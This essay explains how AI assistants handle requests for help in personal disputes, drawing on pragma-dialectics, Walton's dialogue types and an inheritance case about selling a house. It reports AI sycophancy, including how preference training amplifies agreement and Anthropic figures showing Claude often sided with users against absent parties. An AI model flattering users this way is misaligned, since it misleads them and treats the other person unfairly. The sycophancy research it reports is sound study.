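# How AI assistants can support critical discussion when people ask for help in a dispute

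## What happens when someone asks an AI for help in a dispute?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use AI assistants to look things up, write and code, but also to get help with disputes, such as a row with a partner, a complaint about a manager, or a disagreement with a relative over money. The user types in what happened and what they want, and the assistant replies with a verdict, advice, or a message ready to send.

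Unlike most requests to an AI assistant, a request for help in a dispute involves a second person. When someone asks for help against a sister or a colleague, the answer that pleases the user may be unfair to the other person, and may not serve the user well either. How likely an assistant is to give that answer depends partly on how its developers trained it.

### How training on ratings works

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually add a stage in which people judge answers. In the standard method, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by scoring each answer. A wider gap between two scores predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer more often. Finally, developers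 adjust the assistant so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. Many developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, or grades from another AI model.

This recipe rewards whatever the raters pick, so a mild preference among raters can become a nearly constant one in the model. Suppose that, of two equally sound answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60 times in 100. In the usual formula, the odds of preferring an answer are *e* raised to the score gap, so the gap here is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In the textbook version of the last step, training multiplies the odds of giving the higher-scoring answer by *e* raised to the gap divided by the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, that is *e* to the power 4.05, or about 58. An assistant that started out equally likely to give either answer would end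 up giving the agreeable one about 58 times as often as the other. Real training is messier, and developers can push the other way.

People do seem to prefer assistants that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment by the same team, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeing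 or a neutral assistant. People who talked to the agreeing one rated it higher for emotional support, by roughly half a standard deviation, and for validation, by roughly three-quarters. The researchers detected no difference in how useful people found the information from the two assistants.

These participants were choosing someone to talk to, not rating answers to train a model, so the evidence about training is indirect. Still, any training method that asks people which answer they like better will pick up some of this preference. The result is usually called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the merits.

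### How often people ask

Surveys and usage studies mostly measure broader uses of AI than help with disputes. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), working with the Elon University Poll, found that 27% of US adults use AI for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. Those purposes include relationship advice, but also amusement and romantic chat, so the 27% is not an estimate of how many people seek help with a dispute.

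Conversation logs provide somewhat more direct evidence. The most detailed count is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier then identified roughly 38,000, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Relationships made up 12% of those, or about 4,500 conversations, which is roughly seven in every thousand of the 639,000.

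The true share of disputes could be higher or lower than seven in a thousand. That figure includes people asking how to talk to a crush, who have no dispute. It probably leaves out people fighting with a manager, because they were likely counted in the career category, which was more than twice as large. Anthropic also notes that Claude's users are not representative of the public.

ChatGPT has a different mix of uses. Newsday reports OpenAI figures showing that the non-work share of messages rose from about half in August 2024 to 70% by June 2026. Over the same period, the share of messages that OpenAI classes as "self-expression" more than doubled to 9%, a category that combines relationship advice with casual chat and personal reflection. InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), a Ukrainian news item about AI and family conflicts, attributes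 to internal OpenAI documents the claim that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life matters and nearly half of those involve relationship problems. That would be around 7% of conversations, ten times the share on Claude. The claim is second-hand and deserves little weight. Some of the gap could also come from differences in who uses each product and how each company defines its categories.

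The workplace figures are about actual disputes, since a grievance is one by definition. The Global Recruiter's *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge* reported in November 2026 on a survey of UK human-resources professionals by the information company Brightmine, which found that 87% of organisations had seen more grievances written with AI help over the past year. The most common subject of grievances was the employee's relationship with a manager (67%), followed by bullying or harassment (52%) and relationships with colleagues (49%). The employment-law firm Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders across Europe in August and September. LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026) reported that 74% of them said employees were making more use of AI to prepare complaints, grievances or legal claims. The consulting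 and insurance firm Gallagher surveyed 501 UK employers. Of the employers that had seen a rise in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a contributing factor, as Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reported in December.

All three surveys questioned the people who receive complaints, and they often have to guess whether an AI helped with the writing. The finding that 87% of organisations saw an increase also does not show what share of grievances involve AI, which could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 60%. Brightmine's finding that 92% of organisations receiving AI-assisted grievances describe them as overly complex or exaggerated needs similar caution, because it reports employers' opinions of complaints against them. An employee might reply that the assistant did what only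 a lawyer could have done before, and Scottish Legal News concedes that AI can make it easier to raise legitimate concerns. Even so, an employee gains little if nobody can find the complaint in the document. It is hard to dismiss the third of HR professionals who told Brightmine that grievances had become less clear over two years, a period in which most also saw them become more detailed and more legalistic.

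The data on political arguments are much weaker. The closest figure in Pew Research Center's survey is the 13% of US adults who get news from chatbots, but getting news is very different from asking for a reply that will silence a relative in an argument.

Counts of conversations also leave out what people hoped to get. Some want to win. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes an art project in San Francisco where passers-by wrote down their AI secrets and put them in a box. One confessed to having used AI to win an argument, writing, "Lol, not proud, but I won," though one confession isn't evidence of how common this is. Others want to know whether they contributed to the conflict themselves. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young Americans imagine responsible AI for coping with emotions, some participants saw the chatbot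 as a fairly detached audience with whom they could explore that question. About half the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of AI-guided communication, thought that AI had little or no effect on their relationships, though one of them said it made her less harsh.

### Anna, Ben and the house

Anna and Ben have inherited a house worth £300,000. Letting it would bring in £10,000 a year after costs. Savings accounts pay 4.5%. Anna wants to sell, and she needs cash for a deposit. Ben wants to let the house, and he is attached to it. Anna asks an assistant to write a message that will "destroy" Ben's argument.

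The assistant has something to work with. Letting the house returns about 3.3% a year on its value, while £300,000 in savings would earn £13,500, which is £3,500 more than the rent. The sum leaves out tax, the costs of selling and any change in the price of the house, but it would make a punchy text message. There are four things the assistant might do with Anna's request:

- Advocacy is making the strongest case for the user's side against the other person.
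- Refusal is declining to write the message or to take any part in the dispute.
- Steelmanning is stating the strongest version of a position one does not hold, which for Anna means Ben's case for keeping the house.
- Surfacing cruxes is finding the claims on which the disagreement turns, a crux being a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would change their mind about the disputed question.

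An assistant can combine these. It could write Anna's message and add a paragraph on how Ben is likely to reply, or it could decline to "destroy" anything and ask her what would make her willing to keep the house for a year.

### What the assistant has to go on

However it responds, the assistant knows about Ben only what Anna types. Anna is angry and wants a particular answer, and she may leave things out without meaning to. For example, Ben may have offered to lend her the deposit, or he may have done the calculations himself and think the rent is too low. A friend of Anna's might also hear only her side, but the friend may have met Ben and can ring him.

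Assistants do not always allow for this. In its study of guidance conversations, Anthropic used a second automatic classifier to look for sycophancy and found it in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back, occurring in 18% of those guidance conversations compared with 9% of the rest. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. These figures describe models in use in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained partly on made-up relationship conversations of this kind, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance.

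Ben has not agreed to any of this. He may not know that Anna is using an assistant, or that she has described his reasons to it and perhaps pasted in his messages. In a YouGov survey, 9% of Americans, and 18% of those under 30, said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member. If Ben finds out, he may well ask an assistant of his own. A participant in *ASIDE* (2026), a study of young couples who had used AI after a conflict, described this situation as "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other." She said her partner's assistant had kept exaggerating the conflict after hearing only his version, though this is only her side of the story.

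Anna asked for help winning the argument, which is a different aim from resolving the disagreement, and a message can achieve one without the other. Ben might go quiet because he cannot answer the calculation about savings, yet be no more willing to sell. Argumentation theorists call an exchange that aims to resolve a disagreement on its merits a critical discussion, and by that standard his silence would settle nothing. Even a correct calculation could miss what both of them care about. Anna needs her share for a deposit, so she does not plan to leave it in a savings account at 4.5%, and Ben's attachment to the house is not about rates of return. Anna would also still need Ben to agree, since co-owners normally both have to sign before a house can be sold.

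## What is a critical discussion, and what rules does it set?

The idea of a critical discussion comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing at the University of Amsterdam in the 1970s. "Pragma" comes from pragmatics, the study of what people do with words, such as asserting, asking and promising. "Dialectics" is the much older idea of testing a claim against another person's doubts.

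Van Eemeren, in *Argumentation Theory* (2018), separates resolving a disagreement from settling it. Two people can settle a disagreement by drawing lots, taking a vote or asking a third party to decide. Anna and Ben could toss a coin, but the loser would still think the winner was wrong. A standpoint is a position that someone puts forward and has to defend if another person doubts it. Two people resolve their disagreement only if the doubter comes to accept the standpoint, or the person who held it takes it back because the arguments for it did not stand up to criticism.

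In a critical discussion, two people resolve a disagreement by testing a standpoint with arguments. Van Eemeren presents this as an ideal rather than a description of how people talk, and uses it to assess which parts of an exchange help resolve a disagreement and which hinder it. People also negotiate, plan together and quarrel, and those exchanges have other aims.

### The four stages

In the confrontation stage, two people establish that they disagree and what they disagree about. Anna says they should sell the house, and Ben says they should rent it out. If Ben had said only that he wasn't sure about selling, they would still have a disagreement, but only Anna would have a position to defend.

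In the opening stage, Anna and Ben work out who will defend which standpoint and what starting points they share. The person who defends a standpoint is its protagonist, and the person who questions it is its antagonist. Anna and Ben each play both roles, because each has a standpoint and doubts the other's. Their starting points are the facts, values and rules of argument that both accept. For example, they might agree that the house is worth £300,000, that savings pay 4.5%, and that they will ask a letting agent if they disagree about the rent. Van Eemeren considers a critical discussion futile if two people share no starting points.

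The argumentation stage is the part that most people would recognise as arguing. Anna says that savings would earn £3,500 a year more than the rent. Ben can question the content of this argument, perhaps because he thinks the rent would be higher, or its force, by asking why £3,500 a year should outweigh keeping the house. Anna defends her standpoint conclusively only if she answers every such challenge.

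The theory also has procedures for deciding whether a challenge succeeds. If Ben disputes the rent, they check whether they had already agreed on it. If they hadn't, they can ask the agent or have a smaller discussion about the rent alone. If he disputes the argument's force, they ask the critical questions for that type of argument. Anna is arguing from consequences, so one question is whether the consequences she describes are preferable. She may also drop the argument and try a different one.

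In the concluding stage, Anna and Ben decide together how the discussion came out. If Anna has conclusively defended selling, Ben has to withdraw his doubts about it. If he has conclusively attacked her case, she has to withdraw her standpoint. Otherwise, neither has to give way. If they cannot agree on how the discussion came out, the disagreement remains unresolved, though they can start again, with different starting points if they like.

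In real conversations, people skip stages, run them together or leave them unspoken. Siblings, for example, seldom list the facts they agree on. But skipping the opening stage can badly harm a discussion, and Anna and Ben seem to have skipped it. She is arguing as if they had agreed that the house is an investment, but he never agreed to that.

### The ten rules

The full procedure has fifteen rather technical rules. A simplified code of conduct for practical use has ten, sometimes called the Ten Commandments because van Eemeren and Grootendorst worded them as prohibitions. In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is any move that breaks one of the rules and so hinders people from resolving their disagreement on the merits. Logic textbooks traditionally defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't, which fits threats badly because a threat is hardly an argument.

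| Rule | What it asks of people | A breach | The fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Let the other person put forward any standpoint and doubt any standpoint. | Anna says that if Ben mentions letting again, she will stop bringing the children to see him. | Threat (*argumentum ad baculum*) |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint if someone asks you to. | Ben asks why they should sell. Anna replies, "You tell me why we shouldn't." | Shifting the burden of proof |
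| 3. Standpoint | Attack the standpoint that the other person actually put forward. | Ben wants to let the house for two years. Anna attacks the idea of being landlords for life. | Straw man |
| 4. Relevance | Defend a standpoint with arguments, and only with ones that bear on it. | Ben defends letting by describing how hard their parents worked. | Irrelevant argument (*ignoratio elenchi*) |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Stand by what your argument takes for granted, and don't add assumptions to the other person's. | Ben says that they grew up there. Anna replies that he must think nobody should ever sell a childhood home. | Distorting an unexpressed premise |
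| 6. Starting point | Don't pretend that you both agree on something when you don't, or go back on what you did agree. | Anna asks, "Which agent should we use when we sell?" | Loaded question (many questions) |
| 7. Validity | If you spell out your reasoning in full, make sure that it is logically valid. | "If the roof is new, we can let the house. It isn't new, so we can't." | Denying the antecedent |
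| 8. Argument scheme | Otherwise, use a suitable type of argument and apply it correctly. | "If we let it for a year, we'll never get it back," with no reason why. | Slippery slope |
| 9. Concluding | Withdraw a standpoint if its defence fails, and withdraw your doubts if it succeeds. | Ben cannot show that letting is best, so Anna declares that selling must be. | Argument from ignorance (*argumentum ad ignorantiam*) |
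| 10. Language use | Speak clearly, and interpret the other person fairly. | Ben wants to keep the house "for now" and won't say whether he means one year or ten. | Unclearness |

Most of these rules can be broken in several ways. The freedom rule also forbids declaring a subject taboo, appealing to the other person's pity to make them drop their objections, and attacking them personally to disqualify them from the discussion. But a personal attack is not always a fallacy. If Ben supports his view by claiming to be an expert on property, Anna can reasonably point out that he has never owned any.

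The theory classifies moves by how they harm the discussion, so an appeal to authority can break different rules. If Anna says "take it from me, selling is right," she avoids her duty to give reasons, which breaks the second rule. If she gives her own good judgment as the only reason, she breaks the fourth. If she cites her dentist on the property market, she misuses a recognised type of argument, which breaks the eighth. Textbooks traditionally called all three *argumentum ad verecundiam*, but Ben would need to reply to each one differently.

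The rules allow emotion. Van Eemeren objects to emotion used in place of argument, so Ben may say with feeling that he wants to keep the house because his childhood was there. That is a reason, even if Anna gives it little weight. Anna's message about savings rates is also allowed, because it offers a relevant argument and its arithmetic is correct. It would break a rule if the assistant opened it with "since we both want the best return," because Ben has never said that he does.

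### When the rules can't help

People can be expected to follow the rules only if certain conditions hold. Van Eemeren calls these higher-order conditions, a term he borrows from the logicians Else Barth and Erik Krabbe. Some concern state of mind, since people have to be able and willing to reason with each other. His examples of people who fail to meet them are those who are completely drunk or too worked up to think rationally. Other conditions concern circumstances, and are not met when people cannot speak freely without suffering for it.

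When these conditions aren't met, van Eemeren thinks that turning to argument is no use and that people can't be held accountable for not resolving their disagreement that way. So telling Anna, an hour after a screaming row, that she used a straw man would do little good.

Problems of circumstance are easier to miss because they can arise even when nobody does anything wrong in the conversation. An employee who disagrees with a manager about a performance review may keep quiet about the real reason because the same manager decides on promotions. Even if the manager followed all ten rules, made no threats and listened politely, the employee would not be free to object. An assistant that helped the employee write a candid, well-argued reply could leave them worse off. It would also have trouble telling whether the pressure was real, since it would have only the employee's account.

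### Trying to win within the rules

The rules allow Anna to want to win. Early versions of pragma-dialectics included little about persuasion, and van Eemeren and his colleague Peter Houtlosser later added the idea of strategic manoeuvring, the attempt to be effective while staying reasonable. In van Eemeren's account, people do this with every move in an argument. They want the other person to accept what they say, and they also want to be seen as reasonable.

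In strategic manoeuvring, people choose three things at once: which of the available points to make, how to suit it to the listener, and how to phrase it. Anna could leave out the savings rate and ask about the cost of looking after an old house, because Ben cares about the house and would hate to see it decline. As long as the costs are real and she lets him answer, she has chosen her argument well and broken no rule.

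Van Eemeren's example comes from John le Carré's novel *A Perfect Spy*. A charming conman is about to leave his little son after a very short visit and doesn't want him to cry. "Do you love your old man?" he asks. "Well then …" This exchange contains all four stages. The father never states his standpoint, that the boy should not cry, since saying it might make him cry. His question supplies a starting point that the boy won't deny, "well then" turns it into an argument, and the boy is left to draw the conclusion. The argument is certainly effective, but whether it is reasonable seems more doubtful, because it depends on the unspoken premise that people don't cry when someone they love goes away, and the boy gets no real chance to question that premise.

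Van Eemeren says that the manoeuvring has derailed when the wish to be effective overrides reasonableness, and the result is a fallacy. Fallacies can be hard to spot partly because many are ordinary moves taken too far. A warning about what tenants might do to the house can be proper, for example, but a threat may look much like it.

He also describes a strategy of playing down the opponent throughout the discussion by not acknowledging their doubts, ignoring the starting points they propose, belittling their objections and passing over any conclusions they have reached. This may work on a third party who is the real audience, but it is unlikely to convince the opponent. Similarly, a message that "destroys" Ben's argument is unlikely to convince Ben. It is most likely to impress Anna, who reads it first and already agrees with it.

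### Do ordinary people accept the rules?

A code of conduct would be of limited use if only argumentation theorists thought that breaking it was unreasonable. In *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009), van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels report a long series of experiments, begun almost fifteen years earlier, on whether "ordinary arguers" think so too. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), the project's first report, defines ordinary arguers as people with no education in argumentation theory or specific knowledge of it.

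Participants read short dialogues that the researchers had written. Some contained a clear fallacy, and others a comparable move that broke no rule. Participants then rated how reasonable the contribution was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 meaning neither. The experiments covered twenty fallacies, which break four of the ten rules: freedom, obligation to defend, argument scheme and concluding. These are some of the average ratings that van Eemeren reports:

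| Move | Rule it breaks | Fallacy | Sound comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Freedom | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Indirect threat | Freedom | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Insulting the other person | Freedom | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Casting suspicion on their motives | Freedom | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Pointing out that their words or deeds are inconsistent | Freedom | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Appeal to pity | Freedom | 3.86 | 5.06 |
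| Shifting the burden of proof | Obligation to defend | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| "Everyone thinks so" | Argument scheme | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Slippery slope | Argument scheme | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Argument from ignorance | Concluding | 2.56 | 5.56 |

Van Eemeren lists 24 results, counting variants separately. The fallacy scored below the midpoint in 23 of them, and every sound comparison scored above it. Standard deviations for the fallacies ranged from 0.53 to 1.16. The researchers repeated some of the experiments and got much the same pattern. They did this partly to rule out other explanations, such as people marking down rudeness.

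Participants rated only one fallacy above the midpoint, the charge of inconsistency, or *tu quoque* ("you too"). Ben would commit it if he told Anna that she has no right to urge a sale when she kept her own flat against everyone's advice. People found this slightly reasonable, which is understandable, since inconsistency can be a sign that something is wrong with a person's reasons. In the theory, the charge is a fallacy when it shuts the other person out of the discussion. Participants also had trouble judging *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd result. They rated the sound version at 4.39 and a faulty imitation at 3.92, the smallest such gap.

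These results are good evidence that people share the judgments behind four of the rules. They are not direct evidence about the other six, which include the ban on straw men and the rule about starting points. Those two matter a great deal when an assistant has heard only one side. The results also don't show that people have the rules in mind. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, most did not answer. Those who did usually pointed to something in the dialogue and hardly ever to a general principle. In most of the cases examined, people could see that something was wrong but could not name the rule.

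They also saw it in dialogues written to make the fallacy obvious. Van Eemeren acknowledges that fallacies often go unnoticed in real arguments, and he and his colleagues have tried to find out why. In two experiments, they disguised insults as replies to someone wrongly posing as an authority, where a personal attack can be legitimate. Participants consistently rejected the open insults and accepted the legitimate attacks, but they judged the disguised insults substantially less unreasonable than the open ones.

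That finding makes it harder to rely on Ben to notice foul play and protect himself. Language models are good at rewording, so one asked to make an insult sound fair might produce something close to the disguised version, and Anna might not notice either. These experiments didn't include AI-written text, so this is a guess, but it suggests that a polite tone is weak evidence that a message keeps to the rules.

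### What if they agree on something false?

Suppose Anna and Ben follow every rule and disagree only about which option would leave them richer in ten years. Their father always said that house prices double every ten years. They both believe this, so they adopt it as a starting point. Ben argues that by then they would own a house worth £600,000 and would have collected £100,000 in rent, or £700,000 in all, while £300,000 in savings at 4.5% would grow to only about £466,000. Anna checks his arithmetic, finds nothing wrong and withdraws her standpoint.

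But their father was mistaken, and house prices stay flat. The house and the rent come to £400,000, about £66,000 less than the savings, ignoring tax and any interest on the rent. They conducted the discussion very well, but it led them to the wrong answer.

Several philosophers think that cases like this reveal a basic fault in pragma-dialectics. Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, argues that disagreements are worth resolving because when two opinions conflict, at least one must be false, and false opinions lead people to miss their goals. If so, discussion should aim at true or justified belief, and an agreement with no systematic tie to truth will be true only by chance. Someone who is right may even have to put up with disagreement, as Galileo did.

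Lumer adds that if agreement were all that mattered, there would be quicker ways to get it. He borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's caricature of a professional mediator who secretly works out which side gives in more easily and then pressures that side. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would never recommend this, since their rules require argument and logic. Lumer takes this as a sign that they already rely on standards tied to truth. He proposes that they aim openly for justified consensus, in which both people share the conclusion and, ideally, the justification for it.

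Siegel and Biro (2006), in *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, make the point with an uglier case. Two white racists are discussing an election. One plans to vote for a black candidate who reminds him of his father. The other appeals to what they both believe about black people, and the first man changes his mind. They used only premises and rules they both accept, so the disagreement is resolved. But the first man's new belief is not justified, because prejudice is no reason to believe anything about a candidate.

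In the main reply, *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, Garssen and van Laar (2010) discuss a milder example from Biro and Siegel, in which two voters agree that the most handsome candidate should win. They accept that people may argue from that premise, however absurd it looks, because argument is most needed where there is no agreed test of what is true. If only "known truths" could serve as premises, someone would have to decide what counts as one, and that is often what the dispute is about. Either person can still question any starting point in a separate discussion.

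Garssen and van Laar deny that letting people choose their own premises makes the theory relativist. The rules of discussion stay the same for everyone, and an agreed method of reasoning also has to help people find errors. For example, if two roulette players settle a dispute by relying on their shared belief that a run of red makes black more likely, they reach at most what Garssen and van Laar call a pseudo-resolution.

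This rests on a doubt about justification itself. Following the philosopher Hans Albert, they argue that anyone who demands a justification for every belief must give reasons for reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. They prefer to see argument as a way of coping with criticism rather than as a search for secure foundations.

Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, answer that a stopping point need not be arbitrary. Someone who watched the 2010 World Cup final, read about it afterwards and heard others discuss it has good enough reason to believe that the Netherlands lost, unless contrary evidence turns up. Criticism needs evidence too. If someone claims that Amsterdam is Europe's most crowded city, the reply that it has the lowest population density of any European city would be a serious objection, if true, while the reply that it has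 beautiful canals would be no objection. To tell a strong criticism from a weak one, people have to ask how well it supports the conclusion, the kind of question that Garssen and van Laar hoped to avoid.

Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, replies that the model tests whether a standpoint can be maintained against the criticism that someone actually raises, and was not designed to produce consensus about the standpoint's truth or a final justification for it. Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*, has since responded to Garssen and other critics.

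Garssen probably gives the fairest account of what the rules can do, and concedes that they have considerable limits. Ben's standpoint survived every doubt Anna had, but she had no doubts about house prices. The right to question a starting point helps only if someone thinks to use it, and two people who share a false belief are unlikely to. Someone outside the family might be more likely to question it. An assistant with access to house-price records, for example, could point out that prices do not reliably double every ten years, even though neither of them had asked.

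Siegel and Biro suggest that the two theories may complement each other, with pragma-dialectics describing how to conduct a discussion and their own approach describing how to judge an argument. That seems about right for Anna and Ben, who need the rules to get a fair hearing from each other and also need to check what they both take for granted.

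## How can an assistant tell what kind of dispute it is in?

The ten rules of critical discussion suit two people who are testing a standpoint by argument. But Anna and Ben may be bargaining, planning together or quarrelling, and a message that is fair in one kind of exchange can be inappropriate in another. An assistant therefore needs some idea of what kind of exchange they are having before it can judge or improve Anna's message.

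### Six types of dialogue

In their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six dialogue types. Three things define a type: the situation it starts from, what each participant wants, and the goal they share. When two people bargain, for example, each wants the best deal for themselves, but the shared goal is a deal that both can accept. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, describes the types like this:

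| Type | Initial situation | What each participant wants | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People have conflicting opinions | To persuade the other person | To resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A claim needs proof | To find and verify evidence | To prove or disprove the claim |
| Negotiation | People have conflicting interests | To get what they most want | A reasonable settlement that both can live with |
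| Information-seeking | Someone lacks information | To get or give information | To exchange information |
| Deliberation | People face a practical choice | To coordinate their goals and actions | To decide on the best available course of action |
| Eristic | People are in personal conflict | To hit out at the other person | To reveal the deeper basis of the conflict |

Critical discussion is a form of persuasion dialogue. Walton later added a seventh type of dialogue to his list, discovery dialogue, which Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons had proposed in 2001. In an inquiry, people know from the start which claim they are trying to prove, whereas in a discovery dialogue they are still looking for a claim worth testing. Wen and Zhai (2024), in *Classification of Information-Seeking Dialogue*, trace Walton's list back to 1989, when it had eight types, including debate and teaching.

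Like critical discussion, these types are ideals, and real conversations mix them. The quarrel is one of these ideals, and Walton thinks it can do some good by bringing old grievances into the open, where both people can acknowledge them. He distinguishes it from a kind of sparring in which people show off their skill with clever and often tricky arguments. Anna's wish to "destroy" Ben's argument could be a sign of either.

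### Keeping track of commitments

To work out whether Anna has given Ben a good reason to sell, it helps to know what each has already accepted. The philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each participant in a dialogue a commitment store, a running list of the statements they have accepted and not withdrawn. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) treats commitments as things people take on by what they say and do, rather than as states of mind. This helps an assistant, which can't see what Ben believes but could list what he has said.

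The basic moves in formal persuasion dialogues are to claim something, ask why, concede a point or retract one. Hamblin's original set, which Macagno (2008) describes in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, also lets a participant challenge someone to resolve a contradiction. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a similar system to test language models. In the exchange below, Anna defends selling and, to keep things simple, Ben only raises doubts.

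| Move | Anna's store | Ben's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna claims that they should sell. | They should sell. | Empty |
| 2. Ben asks why. | They should sell. | Empty |
| 3. Anna argues that savings would earn more than the rent. | They should sell. Savings would earn more. They should choose whatever earns more (unspoken). | Empty |
| 4. Ben concedes that savings would earn more, but asks why they should choose whatever earns more. | No change | Savings would earn more. |
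| 5. Anna retracts the idea that they should choose whatever earns more. | They should sell. | Savings would earn more. |
| 6. Anna argues that she needs her half for a deposit. | They should sell. She needs her half for a deposit. That is a good enough reason to sell (unspoken). | Savings would earn more. |

When Anna retracts a point at the fifth move, she also loses the point about savings. Under a rule that Krabbe (1999) proposes in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, someone who gives up one part of an argument also gives up the other parts that depended on it, though not the conclusion. Anna can still say that they should sell, but she needs a new reason.

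Ben's concession commits him to less than a claim would. In Krabbe's account, people have to defend their claims if challenged, but someone who concedes a point only allows the other person to use it. Anna therefore can't demand that Ben prove that savings would earn more. But if he had also conceded that they should choose whatever earns more, he would have had to accept selling or take back one of his concessions. Under Walton's similar definition of rational persuasion, Anna rationally persuades Ben if he doesn't accept her claim at first, she gives him a valid argument for it, and he accepts all the premises.

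An argument meant for Ben therefore has to start from Ben's store, which is the one an assistant knows least about. In the exchange above, the calculation about savings fails because Ben never accepted that income should decide the matter. A sensible first step would be to ask Anna what Ben has agreed to.

Some commitments are harder to find because nobody has put them into words. Walton and Krabbe call these dark-side commitments. In one of Walton's examples, a man called Smith has often lectured his wife on putting family before work. When their daughter falls ill at day care, he argues that he should stay in a business meeting. His behaviour suggests a commitment to putting work first, and his wife can fairly ask whether he meant what he said. Anna may suspect Ben of something similar, but an assistant that has heard only her side should suggest that she ask him about it rather than assume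 she is right.

### When one dialogue turns into another

A dialectical shift is a move from one type of dialogue to another during an exchange. In a standard example that Walton repeats, two people are deliberating about how to hang a picture and work out that they need a hammer and a nail. One knows where to find a hammer, the other has a good idea where to get a nail, and they stop to negotiate who will fetch which. The negotiation helps the deliberation because they can't hang the picture until they have both.

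His example of a harmful shift is a union-management negotiation in which the two sides start attacking each other bitterly. The quarrel brings them no closer to a settlement and may end in a strike. In both examples, the shift is good or bad depending on whether the second dialogue helps people reach the goal of the first.

A harmful shift can be hard to notice when people keep up the form of the earlier dialogue. Walton quotes an exchange from Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons in December 1989. The leader of the opposition, John Turner, asked why the finance minister didn't apply his new sales tax to all the lies his party had told in the last election campaign, since the deficit would then disappear overnight. The question was about tax only in form, and the minister replied that he had heard "a lot of needless abuse." Walton adds that people who are personally attacked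 are tempted to attack back, which can turn a discussion into a quarrel.

Anna and Ben might pause their deliberation to ask a letting agent about rents, or to bargain over who would deal with the tenants, and both shifts would help. If Ben answered the calculation about savings with "you hardly ever visited Dad," he would start a quarrel. An assistant could help Anna return to discussing the house, but a reply that ignored the remark might not work. If Ben feels he did all the caring, that may be part of why he won't sell.

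*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, describes designs in which a separate "control layer" selects the dialogue type and manages switches between types. People texting their sister don't announce these switches, so an assistant has to infer them.

### The same argument in different dialogues

Suppose Anna tells Ben that she will ask a court to order a sale if they can't agree by June. In a negotiation this may be legitimate, because Ben learns what will happen if there is no deal. Walton cites research suggesting that some threats contribute to the goals of negotiation. In a critical discussion, the same statement would put pressure on Ben without giving him a reason to think selling is the better choice.

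Macagno makes a similar point about the charge that someone doesn't practise what they preach. A smoker could use it very effectively against an anti-smoking campaigner who also smokes and is trying to persuade him to stop. It would be much less effective if the campaigner were negotiating with a tobacco company, presumably because a deal depends less on sincerity.

Even an apparent agreement can mean different things. If Ben says, "Fine, we could sell in two years," he may now think that selling is right, or he may be offering a concession in the hope of getting something back. In Walton's account, a commitment in negotiation is usually the second kind. If Ben is making an offer and the assistant drafts a reply beginning "since you agree that we should sell," the reply treats his offer as an admission, and he might be slower to make another offer.

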